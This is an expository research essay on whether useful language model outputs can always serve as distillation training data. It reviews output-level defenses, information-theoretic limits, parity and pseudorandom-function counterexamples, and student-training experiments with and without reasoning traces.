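# The argument that any language model output useful to a human is usable training data

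## What the claim says and where it comes from

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run and keep much of the original's ability. A company that sells access to a language model must send text to its customers, who can store that text and train a different model on it. Providers forbid this in their terms of service. Some also look for output-level defenses, which would change the returned text so that it stays useful to a reader but makes poor training material. According to one argument, no such defense can work, because whatever makes an answer informative to a person also makes it informative to a model in training.

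"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, traces that meaning to 2015 work by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student model learns to match the teacher's probability distribution. Outsiders cannot do that through an API (the interface through which programs send prompts to a model) because it does not expose the necessary probabilities. They can instead collect the teacher's text and train their own model to predict it.

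### How a student learns from text

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a worked answer of the kind a student model trains on. The problem is to find how far Jack has driven in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The teacher model writes that a year has three four-month periods, multiplies 37,000 by 3 to get 111,000 miles a year, and multiplies that by 9 to get 999,000 miles.

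Training goes through this answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Take the point just after "37,000 × 3 =". Given the problem and the answer so far, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The teacher's text supplies the actual one, and the student pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Treat "111,000" as a single token for simplicity: a student that gave it a probability of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.9 incurs about 0.1. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the total is

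$$L(\theta) = \sum_t -\log p(y_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}, x; \theta)$$

where θ stands for the student's parameters. The training program computes how the total would change with each parameter and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nobody tells the student that a year has three four-month periods. The update only makes the teacher's continuation more likely next time, and with enough varied problems the student also gets better at ones it has never seen.

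A provider could keep its outputs from being useful as training data by returning nothing worth learning, but then it would have nothing to sell. Several providers do hide the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, and show a summary instead. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a paper on one output-level defense, counts such restrictions among the harms of distillation, which it says gives providers an incentive to cut traces short and obscure token probabilities at their users' expense. Competition limits how much providers can withhold. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that customers would choose a better model with weak defenses over a well-defended one that is harder to use. Leading developers are unlikely to give up their APIs soon, according to Interconnects,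 and one that offered only its own chat application would still be showing text to its customers.

### The argument and its ancestry

The clearest published statement of the claim is in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), which found in experiments that most output-level defenses barely hindered the student model. Jiang calls the defender's problem a dual-use dilemma, because "any API output that is useful to legitimate users is also useful for distillation." Jiang argues that distillation extracts the functional mapping from prompts to responses, which is also what gives users value.

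From the outside, a language model is a function, usually a random one, that takes a prompt and returns a response. Customers pay for responses to the prompts they care about, and a student model trains on prompts paired with responses from the same function. So the text has no obvious part that is useful for training but irrelevant to customers, which a provider could hold back.

That much is persuasive, but the step from "the same mapping" to "useful to both" is less secure. A customer with one question needs one response, while a student model needs many, in a form that lets it work out responses to other prompts. A list of correct final answers is a faithful sample of the mapping but may still be poor training data, and Jiang's own mathematics results include a case like that.

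Jiang also draws a narrower conclusion about paraphrase. If rewording keeps a response correct and preserves roughly the same information, a student trained on the reworded text should do about as well as one trained on the original. Jiang presents this as an empirical observation, "not a formal impossibility proof", based on one teacher and one student from the same model family and a very simple attacker. Jiang doesn't prove the broader dilemma either, but offers it as an explanation of the results.

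The underlying idea predates chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described a tension between keeping a model confidential and giving the public access to it. They worked with simpler predictors, such as decision trees, and showed that withholding the model's confidence scores did not rule out potentially harmful copying. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) came closer to explaining the idea by comparing copying a model to active learning, in which a learner chooses examples and asks an oracle to label them. In this comparison, a prediction service that answers correctly is the oracle. They concluded that defenders of classifiers get "no free lunch" and might have to sacrifice accuracy, but left this for others to investigate.

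In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues wrote without qualification that defenses that truncate or distort outputs necessarily trade robustness against usefulness to legitimate users. They proposed leaving the outputs unchanged and making users perform a computation before reading them.

Javaheri and colleagues give the most concrete version of the argument for language models. A researcher and someone collecting data to improve a rival model's proofs may both ask a model how to prove a theorem. If the model leaves out steps, the collector has to do more work and the researcher gets a worse proof. Allouah and colleagues are more cautious, writing only that outputs that make a model more useful *can* also make it easier to imitate.

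Others have tried to build what the argument rules out. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a talk on the defense of that name, Kolter asked whether a company could release a model whose samples are useful to users but do not improve a student model trained on them. *DOGe* (2025) describes how to train a teacher model to give correct answers through reasoning that a student finds hard to follow. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said it was working on safeguards to make outputs less effective for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". If Jiang's dilemma holds in its strongest form, Anthropic cannot achieve this by changing the text.

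### Three claims under one name

"Full strength" covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them often does little for the others.

The some-signal claim is that every output that helps a reader also contains something a student can learn. This is the most modest reading and the closest to Jiang's sentence, but it still has to specify a student and a task. Here, an output's learning value means how much training on it, together with its prompt, improves that student on that task. A student that already solves problems like Jack's will gain next to nothing from the worked answer, however helpful a person finds it. Learning value can also be negative. Interconnects reports that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse. So even if every useful output contains something to learn, it won't always be good training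 data for every student.

The trade-off claim is that a provider cannot make an output much worse for student models without making it about as much worse for readers. Someone can accept the some-signal claim and deny this one if they think a clever defense could remove most, but not all, of the learning value with little harm to readers. Jiang's discussion conflates the two claims. The quoted sentence is about whether any signal is present, while the accompanying remark that rewording cannot degrade one kind of value without degrading the other is about how much one falls relative to the other.

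The copying claim is that useful outputs contain enough information to reproduce the teacher's ability at an affordable cost. This could be true of ordinary, unaltered outputs even if the trade-off claim were false and a good defense existed. It could also be false even if the trade-off claim were true and providers couldn't protect their outputs without making them less useful, because rivals who trained on those outputs could still fall well short of the teacher's ability.

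The newsletter Interconnects accepts the some-signal claim but rejects the copying claim. Commenting on Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had collected its model's outputs on a large scale, it describes training on model-generated text as arguably the most useful everyday method an AI researcher has, and grants that the collected text could meaningfully improve a model. It still declines to call distillation a crucial factor in those companies' results. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from how its own attempts at problems score, and another model's text cannot replace those attempts.

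This is a practitioner's judgment, and the reason behind it is weaker than it may appear. When Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on mathematics, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, so training on a teacher's text may give reinforcement learning a better start. The blog post *Distilling The Moat* (2026) agrees that distillation in practice reproduces only part of the teacher, but objects that a rival which already has a good model needs only the parts it lacks. Much of the disagreement over copying is about whether "the teacher's ability" means everything the teacher can do or one skill that a competitor wants.

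### One output and a million

A person can benefit from a single answer, while a student model benefits from a large collection of them. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning, which looks harmless on its own but looks different when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *Adversarial Distillation*, an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, notes that the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the collector obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

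The some-signal claim is about single outputs, so it cannot settle the copying claim, which is about collections of outputs. A defense also cannot be judged from a single altered response. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), whether an output-altering defense works is undefined until someone specifies the attacker's capabilities, including how many queries they can make and how much data they can gather.

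Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied halfspaces, classifiers that divide the possible inputs with a single flat boundary, by querying a prediction service. At Amazon's rates, nine cents' worth of queries was enough to extract most of them. When the service randomly changed some of its predictions, regardless of the query, the cost rose fortyfold but was still only $3.65, and honest customers would also get wrong answers at random. Language models are vastly more complicated than halfspaces, so these figures don't show what copying one would cost. But the case does show that a defense can make each output less reliable and still leave enough information in the outputs as a whole to copy the model.

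### Useful for what?

"Useful to a reader" can also mean several things. Someone filling in Jack's mileage form needs only the number 999,000. Someone who doubts the number needs a way to check it. A pupil wants the method explained clearly enough to use on the next problem. A programmer who asks for a mileage calculator wants code that runs, and may never read it.

These needs call for different text, so the dual-use argument is strongest when the user wants the steps themselves, as with code or a proof, and weakest when the user wants only an answer. Jiang tested a defense that removes the working from responses. For a mathematics problem, it leaves only an answer such as "42". A customer who wanted the number keeps it, if it is still right, but the student model loses the steps. For a programming task, it removes the explanatory comments but leaves the function, which still shows the logic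 of the solution. Jiang hypothesizes that this is why student models kept learning to code under every defense in the study.

Checking an answer sometimes requires the full working, but not always. For example, anyone told that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can confirm it by multiplying, without learning how to find factors. A provider could in principle serve that reader well while withholding the method, but a student model would still get a correct question-answer pair to train on.

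Most experiments on output-level defenses reduce all of this to one number, the teacher's accuracy on a benchmark with the defense switched on. Jiang, for example, measures the loss to users as the proportion of the teacher's benchmark score that the defense removes. One of the three benchmarks used there has a model grade open-ended answers, but mathematics benchmarks generally grade only the final answer. A bare "999,000" then scores the same as the full solution, and so does a solution with gibberish in the middle.

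The gibberish is a real problem. Kolter showed samples from a defended teacher that was still about 80 percent accurate. Most of the reasoning looked normal, but fragments of XML-RPC, a format that programs use to call one another, appeared in problems about middle-school students and their money. To measure readability separately from accuracy, Allouah and colleagues compared two defenses that left the teacher almost equally accurate on a set of grade-school word problems, at 82.1 and 81.6 percent. A language model graded the reasoning from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify each step, see its relevance and check it, and one defense produced more high-scoring traces than the other. A human rater who did not know which teacher wrote each trace agreed fairly well with the model's grades (a weighted kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), though on only 30 traces.

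A natural way to test the trade-off claim is to measure the break-even ratio, which is the number of percentage points of accuracy the student loses for each point the teacher's users lose. At a ratio of 1, a defense does no better than serving a weaker model, and a ratio well above 1 counts against the claim. But if the users' loss includes only lost teacher accuracy, a defense that garbles the reasoning and leaves the final answers intact will score too well, because the measure omits the harm to users who wanted to check the reasoning or learn from it.

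## What information theory and learning theory prove

The dual-use argument turns on the word "informative", which information theory defines exactly. Take a question *Q* whose answer someone doesn't know, such as which of four towns a firm has registered in. The entropy of *Q* measures that person's uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Q) = \sum_q p(q)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(q)}$$

For four equally likely towns it is 2 bits. If a model's output *O* rules out two of the towns, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the output supplied 1 bit. Mutual information is this reduction, averaged over the outputs the model might give:

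$$I(Q;O) = H(Q) - H(Q \mid O)$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if *Q* and *O* are independent, so that no output should change anyone's mind about *Q*. The data processing inequality adds a limit. Let *R* be anything a person or program works out from *O* without going back to the teacher. Then

$$I(Q;R) \le I(Q;O)$$

Processing a text cannot add information about *Q* to it.

The data processing inequality supports the core of the argument. Let *Q* be something the teacher knows. If an output rightly changes a reader's beliefs about *Q*, the mutual information between the output and *Q* is above zero. By the inequality, the stored text contains at least as much information about *Q* as the reader took from it, so anyone who collects the text has that information too.

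But these formulas don't measure the effort of extracting the information or whether it helps a model answer the next prompt. For example, a service might look up unlisted ten-digit telephone numbers that a phone company assigned at random. Each reply carries about 33 bits and is exactly what the customer needs. A student model can memorize the replies, but even a million of them won't help it predict a number it hasn't seen.

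An answer can also be worth paying for when its mutual information is zero. The distance Jack drove, 999,000 miles, follows from the numbers in the question. An observer with unlimited computing power could work it out from the prompt, so the teacher's answer gives that observer zero bits about the distance. The customer pays to avoid doing the calculation. The online essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* applies the same point to training. Game transcripts from Stockfish, a chess program, contain nothing that the rules of chess don't already imply, yet a language model trained on enough of them can play fairly good fast chess without searching ahead. On this account, the student absorbs computation that Stockfish has already done, and the data processing inequality has no bearing on the value of that computation.

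### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the all-powerful observer with a limited one. They start from a set *V* of prediction rules, containing every rule the observer is able to apply. A rule *f* takes an output and returns a probability for each possible answer to *Q*. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under the best rule in the set:

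$$H_V(Q \mid O) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[O](Q)\right]$$

The penalty is the same negative logarithm that a student model incurs during training. Usable information is the amount by which seeing the output lowers it, where ∅ stands for seeing nothing:

$$I_V(O \to Q) = H_V(Q \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Q \mid O)$$

If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, usable information can be zero even when mutual information is high. Suppose *O* is a pair of random bits and *Q* is whether they differ. The pair determines *Q*, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But an observer that can only add up weighted inputs and convert the total to a probability can do no better than guess, so the usable information for that observer is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes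 the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can be rich in total information and poor in information that a linear predictor can use.

Processing data can also increase its usable information, even though the data processing inequality shows that it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so encryption destroys no information in Shannon's sense. But an observer who can process only ordinary language gets almost no usable information from the message until it is decrypted, which makes plenty available.

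Usable information is defined by the best rule in *V*, but a student has to find a good rule from examples. A neural network may be large enough to represent a rule that its training will never reach. To describe a student properly, *V* would have to contain only the rules that the student's training can reach from its starting weights.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, came closer to measuring what a learner takes away from a whole dataset *D*. They consider programs *P* that assign probabilities to data and run within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

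$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(D)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of the winning program, |*P*\*|, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures, in bits, the structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract. The second term, evaluated at *P*\*, measures the bits that remain unpredictable. A configuration file full of random access keys has many unpredictable bits and hardly any epiplexity, even though it is very useful to the person who needs the keys.

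A training curve gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. When a model trains on coin flips, its loss stays at about one bit per flip. On structured data the loss falls, and the area between the curve and its final level approximates how much the model learned. Finzi and colleagues also have a more rigorous method, in which a student model trains on data generated by a teacher model and the researchers add up the gaps between the two models' predictions during training. This is a form of distillation, so epiplexity is well suited to this debate. They warn that it does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. For example, a student could learn a lot about its teacher's prose style from a million outputs without learning any of its mathematics.

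### One text, two observers

A human reader and a student model may therefore get different amounts of usable information from the same text. Jack's worked answer has usable information for a pupil who cannot do the arithmetic, but almost none for a student model that already can. The model can also get more than the reader, when a pattern shows only across thousands of replies.

A defender would like text that is usable by one observer but not the other, as encrypted text is. But the person collecting data is also a customer, so if readers receive a key, the collector does too and can decrypt the text before training on it. The collector can also undo any scrambling that a reader can undo with reasonable effort, or pay for a program that does. A measure of the usable information for the student must therefore account for everything its owner can do to the text first, which rules out many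 easy defenses.

Undoing a disguise applied to the text doesn't fully close the gap between being useful to a human and being usable as training data. A student model needs a rule that works on other questions, and undoing the disguise won't supply that rule if the text never contained it in an accessible form.

### A defense based on mutual information

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this theory into a defense in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. Their method protects logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Logits reveal far more than the chosen token does, but outsiders usually see only text, so the defense protects information that providers can simply withhold.

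Let *X* be the text so far, *Y* the correct next token and *Z* the teacher's logits. The defense aims to minimize the conditional mutual information

$$I(X;Z \mid Y) = H(X \mid Y) - H(X \mid Z, Y)$$

Someone who already knows the correct token can still learn about the text so far from the logits. Two sentences may both continue with "bank", but the other likely tokens will differ if one sentence is about rivers and the other about loans. According to Fang and colleagues, these differences make logits better training material than the token alone.

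They leave the teacher unchanged and multiply its logits by a matrix *M*, giving *Z′* = *MZ*. A full matrix over the whole vocabulary would be enormous, so they use *M* = *E* + *AB*, where *E* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and *A* and *B* are two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 32. At the start *B* is all zeros and the logits come out unaltered. Training then repeats the following steps:

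1. Take a batch of problems with correct solutions, and compute the teacher's original and altered logits.
2. Work out how each version would update a proxy student, a stand-in model that the defender uses to predict what an unknown student would learn. Call the two updates *g* and *g′*.
3. Adjust *A* and *B* to reduce the loss

$$L_M = -\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p_M(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) + \lambda\,\cos(g, g')$$

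Here *q* is the problem, *o* is its correct solution of *l* tokens, and *p_M* is the teacher's probability after the matrix is applied. The first term keeps the correct token likely, which protects users. The second pushes the altered update away from the direction of the original one. The cosine between the two updates began near 1 and settled at about −0.2, so the altered logits moved the proxy student slightly in the opposite direction to the original update.

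The teachers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each taught smaller models from their own family. Students that the defender had not trained against all did worse. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, they lost 4.5 points on average across both families, and 12 at most. One student added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$794 instead of \$694, then repeated its answer without stopping. On MATH-500, a harder set used only with the Qwen models, students lost 5.6 points on average while the teacher lost 3.4, falling from 53.8 to 50.4 percent, which gives a break-even ratio of about 1.6.

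The ratio applies only if the attacker keeps using the damaged logits. All the students also trained on correct solutions from the dataset, and on MATH-500 those solutions alone gave better results than the solutions plus the defended logits. A sensible attacker would notice this and discard the logits. That attacker loses 3.2, 2.6 and 5.0 points on the three student sizes, an average of 3.6, compared with the best result from undefended logits. The teacher's users lose 3.4 points, so the ratio is then close to 1. On GSM8K, the largest Qwen student still did better with defended logits than without any logits, scoring 70 to 72 percent against 68.

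Does the theory limit what every possible student could learn? Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying by a matrix cannot increase the conditional mutual information:

$$I(X;Z \mid Y) \ge I(X;Z' \mid Y)$$

This is the data processing inequality again, and it holds for any matrix, including one that leaves the logits unchanged. A matrix of the form *E* + *AB* also has an inverse except in special cases. When it does, anyone who knows the matrix can recover the original logits, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and the defense has removed no information in Shannon's sense. Any harm to students must then come from making the information harder to use in gradient training. The second loss term targets that directly, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous proof linking it to mutual information. It also worked better against the proxy students than against others,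 with an average drop of 8.8 points on GSM8K.

Fang and colleagues note that if the conditional mutual information fell to zero because the logits revealed only the correct token, distillation would become ordinary training on correct tokens. A language model's answer is a sequence of such tokens, so reducing this information to zero would still leave the answer usable as training data.

*Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (Ye, Hamidi and Yang, 2025) had already used this quantity to protect image classifiers. In the paper, a classifier counts as undistillable if training a student on its output probabilities, by any method, works no better than training the student alone on correct labels with label smoothing. The paper's classifiers met this standard against every method tested, and were more accurate than conventionally trained ones. On this evidence,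 the claimed trade-off between usefulness and protection fails for an image classifier's probabilities, at least against known methods. But the test assumes the attacker already has the correct labels, whereas someone copying a language model is often trying to obtain correct answers.

### The parity counterexample

The claim is universal, so a single service whose useful answers can't serve as training data would refute it. In a simple candidate from learning theory, a customer sends a string of 100 bits, and the service reports whether the number of 1s at three secret positions is odd or even. If the positions are 4, 31 and 77, a string with 1, 0 and 1 there has two 1s, so the reply is "even". This reply fully serves a customer who needs that fact about that string.

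There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100. Any two of these candidates give opposite answers on exactly half of all strings, so a random query rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 25 random queries, the expected number of wrong candidates left is 161,699 / 2²⁵, or about 0.005. In Shannon's sense, 25 one-word answers almost surely reveal the secret. A computer can also find it easily by checking every candidate.

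Gradient training is harder, because a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. A model that has settled on positions 4, 31 and 76 is right half the time if even one of those positions is wrong. If +1 stands for "even" and −1 for "odd", the product of two different parity functions is the parity of the positions that belong to only one of the two sets. This product averages to zero over random strings, so different parities are uncorrelated.

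Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the training signal. They considered the gradient of the average loss over all inputs and asked how much it varies with the identity of the secret function. For a family ℋ of mutually uncorrelated candidates,

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

where *G* bounds how strongly the model's prediction responds to its parameters. The reason is that no function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets at once. It has a fixed budget of squared correlation to spread over all the candidates, and a typical candidate gets a tiny share.

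When the secret is a set of three positions out of 100, the part of the gradient that depends on it is typically at most about *G*/400. That signal is weak, but perhaps still enough to learn from. With 50 secret positions, there are about 10²⁹ candidates and the bound falls to about *G* divided by 3 × 10¹⁴, far below the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. A bigger network doesn't help, because the bound holds for any architecture.

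Experiments show the failure at much smaller sizes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network large enough to represent any parity, but at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing in reasonable time. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on the parity of a secret half of the positions in 32-bit strings. It had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

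Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves the same problem quickly. Each position gets an unknown that is 1 if the position is secret and 0 if it isn't. Each query then gives one equation in 100 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A little over a hundred random queries are almost always enough, whether there are three secret positions or fifty. The method needs correct answers because it adds equations together, so one wrong answer spoils every equation derived from it. A service could defeat this method by deliberately giving some wrong answers, but those would also mislead honest customers.

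Wies and colleagues point out that the impossibility result for parities covers gradient descent on the full average loss. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates on a few examples at a time, can learn parities efficiently from a complex, specially designed starting point. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from the gradients on separate random inputs, taken individually rather than averaged. Nobody trains language models from such starting points, so gradient training still fails on parities in practice. But parity is a counterexample only for students that learn in the usual way, because an attacker who suspected a parity could write a short program and copy the service perfectly.

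### Functions that no efficient learner can predict

Pseudorandom functions come in families, with one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient procedure can tell the function from one whose outputs are each chosen independently at random, even if it can choose which inputs to query. In 1986, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build such functions. Their security rests on the assumption, which underlies much of modern cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

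No efficient learner can study a pseudorandom function's past outputs and then predict new ones noticeably better than chance. If one could, its success would distinguish the function from a truly random one, which by definition no efficient method can do. This covers every efficient method, including gradient training, Gaussian elimination and methods not yet invented.

Suppose a shop's assistant is a language model connected to a program that holds a secret key. The assistant gives each customer a collection code computed from the order number with that key, and the warehouse checks the code before handing over the goods. The code is useful to the customer, but a rival who trains a model on a million orders and their codes can only teach it the codes' format and have it memorize those million pairs. The model can't produce a valid code for the next order except by luck. In Shannon's sense,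 a modest number of codes would determine the key, because only one key would fit them all, but finding it would take an impossibly long search.

Epiplexity leads to the same conclusion. A pseudorandom generator is a closely related device that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time finds almost *n* bits of unpredictability and almost no structure in *n* bits of its output. Ordinary entropy would count only the bits of the seed.

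### When the steps are visible

But people rarely ask a language model for one unexplained bit. They ask for explanations, which include steps. Suppose the parity service also reported the intermediate result for positions 4 and 31, without naming the positions. A student could first search the 4,950 possible pairs for the one that explains this result, then search the remaining 98 positions for the third. Each search is small and gives its own feedback, so the student can tell when it has found the pair.

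Wies and colleagues proved a general version of this observation. In their setup, each training example contains the input, the correct result of every intermediate step, and the final answer, in that order. If each step depends on only a fixed number of earlier values, a simple recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, can learn the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the input size. The result extends to every function computable in polynomial time, because each can be broken into a polynomial number of elementary logic operations. For some of these functions, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner trained without the intermediate steps can do noticeably better than guessing.

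The theorem applies even to pseudorandom functions. If the shop's assistant wrote out every logical operation behind each collection code, a student could learn to produce the codes. The theorem therefore supports the dual-use argument in its most persuasive case from the previous section, where the customer wants the working itself.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to compute parity in a single update, given somewhat more than *d*² examples for strings of length *d*, with the calculation arranged as a tree. For 32 secret bits in a 64-bit string, the first layer of the tree gives the parity of 16 pairs, the next combines those results in pairs, and so on, for 31 results in all. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 positions out of 64, but at each step the model has to pick one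 pair out of at most a few thousand. The architecture helps because it already includes the operation that turns two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

In experiments with 100,000 strings of 64 bits, the version trained only on final answers got stuck almost at once. Its outputs were near zero for every input, midway between the values for odd and even. A second version had the correct steps as targets but had to build each one on its own earlier guesses. It improved on the early steps, became unstable, and never did better than chance on the final answer. The version that received the correct earlier steps during training solved the problem. Kim and Suzuki also got a model to learn without correct earlier steps to build on, by adding a check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

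Ordinary distillation falls on the favorable side of this comparison because a student training on a reasoning trace predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens, not its own. Its mistakes can accumulate later, when it generates from its own tokens, but Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at each step. With 31 steps and a 0.1 percent error rate at each, the final error rate is at most 3.1 percent.

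However, an explanation can be helpful without meeting the conditions of these theorems. The steps must be complete and correct, and each must be simple enough to learn by itself. A teacher's written solution skips the obvious parts, words the same step in different ways, and may omit most of the computation inside the model. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate results would give a comparable advantage.

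### Which claims survive

The copying claim is not universally true, because the collection codes are useful but no practical number of them lets a rival reproduce the service.

The trade-off claim is also false, as the theorem on intermediate steps shows. Suppose a student can learn a function only with the steps, and a customer wants only the final answer. If the steps are deleted, the customer loses nothing, but the student's accuracy on new inputs drops from nearly perfect to chance. No finite break-even ratio describes this case. A customer who wanted to check or learn the method, however, would lose about as much as the student.

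The some-signal claim is true in two weak senses. An output that tells a reader something about the teacher's knowledge has nonzero mutual information with that knowledge, and a student with enough capacity can memorize the output in case the same prompt comes up again. But if learning value means improvement on new prompts, which is what a competitor usually wants, the collection codes are a counterexample to this claim too.

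In most respects, ordinary outputs don't much resemble these counterexamples. A parity or a pseudorandom function depends on a secret drawn at random from a huge set, and a guess close to the secret is no more useful than one far from it. Many problems resemble Jack's, and a student that learns to turn a rate per four months into a rate per year will do better on a lot of them. The student also starts with extensive knowledge of language and mathematics, and the response often includes the steps. The teacher got most of its abilities through gradient training, so gradient training can probably find them.

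That last point has a gap, because a teacher may have learned a skill from worked examples or by practicing with long reasoning traces, and then return only the result. Its answers could be much harder to learn from than the material it was trained on. Wies and colleagues cite a modest example from earlier work on eight-digit addition, where models trained with intermediate calculations were more than 99 percent accurate and models trained without them were about 35 percent accurate. The steps made a large difference even though addition is nothing like a cryptographic secret. Still, the models trained without them learned something from the answers alone, as models did from the chess transcripts.

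Among ordinary outputs, the bare final answer to a long calculation is therefore the most like the parity service, while worked solutions and code are among the least like it. Theory doesn't establish where the line between them falls. Wies and colleagues write that it is still unclear which tasks a model can learn from final answers and which need intermediate steps, and that understanding remains very limited for practical architectures. A provider that wants to shorten its answers therefore can't use a theorem to determine which steps a student could do without.

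## How much students learn from plain, reworded and shortened outputs

Researchers can find out which parts of a teacher's text matter by training students on different versions of it and comparing the students' abilities. The first large study of this kind for chatbots used ordinary replies.

### Chatbot replies in 2023

By early 2023, several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations gathered from public sources. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' replies to new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated roughly 70 percent of the best student's replies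 as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On benchmarks of factual questions, general knowledge and coding, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and extra data didn't help. They had picked up ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, an untuned LLaMA model also gave a list 13 percent of the time, while a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81 percent of the time. When the researchers asked a student how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong.

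Training on a narrower task worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions with answers of a few words each, modeled on the Natural Questions benchmark. LLaMA 13B scored 20 on that benchmark before fine-tuning, 15 after fine-tuning on the broad collection of conversations, and 27 after fine-tuning on the 6,000 short answers. ChatGPT scored 31. The benchmark counts only exact matches, so part of these changes may come from format. A model can lose the point for a correct answer if it gives that answer within a longer paragraph, and training on short answers would fix that.

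Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model already knows. Matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied set of its outputs, or a better starting model. So students did learn from ordinary outputs in 2023, but much of what they learned was style. The claim that they could copy the teacher looked false for its full range of abilities, though they could match it on a single narrow task.

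### What reasoning traces changed

Starting models are much better than they were then, and teachers now write long reasoning traces, so either change could explain a later success. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) held the starting model fixed and varied the text. The researchers collected 20,480 correct responses that Qwen3-32B wrote to math problems, each with a reasoning trace followed by a step-by-step written solution. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on the whole responses and another on the written solutions alone.

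| Percent correct | Before training | Written solution only | Trace and solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 82.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 14.7 | 17.0 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming problems) | 37.5 | 40.3 | 55.1 |

Deleting the traces removed about three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of it on AIME. The remaining text is close to what customers see when a provider hides the trace but still explains the answer.

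The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the teacher's scores as 97.2 on MATH-500 and 81.4 on AIME 2024. The test settings differ somewhat, but about 20,000 traces seem to have closed most of the gap between the student's scores and the teacher's. This is far better evidence for the copying claim than anything from 2023, at least for math and within one model family. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) also found that students improved as the trace data grew along every axis it examined, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had seen a plateau.

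Students seem to learn a way of working from the traces more than any particular piece of math. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on traces from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, and it scored 41.7 on AIME, far above the student trained on written solutions to real math problems. A weaker starting model, InternLM2.5-20B, rose only from 1.7 to 16.7 on AIME after training on the full math traces. But students trained without traces scored higher on following instructions and on open-ended replies.

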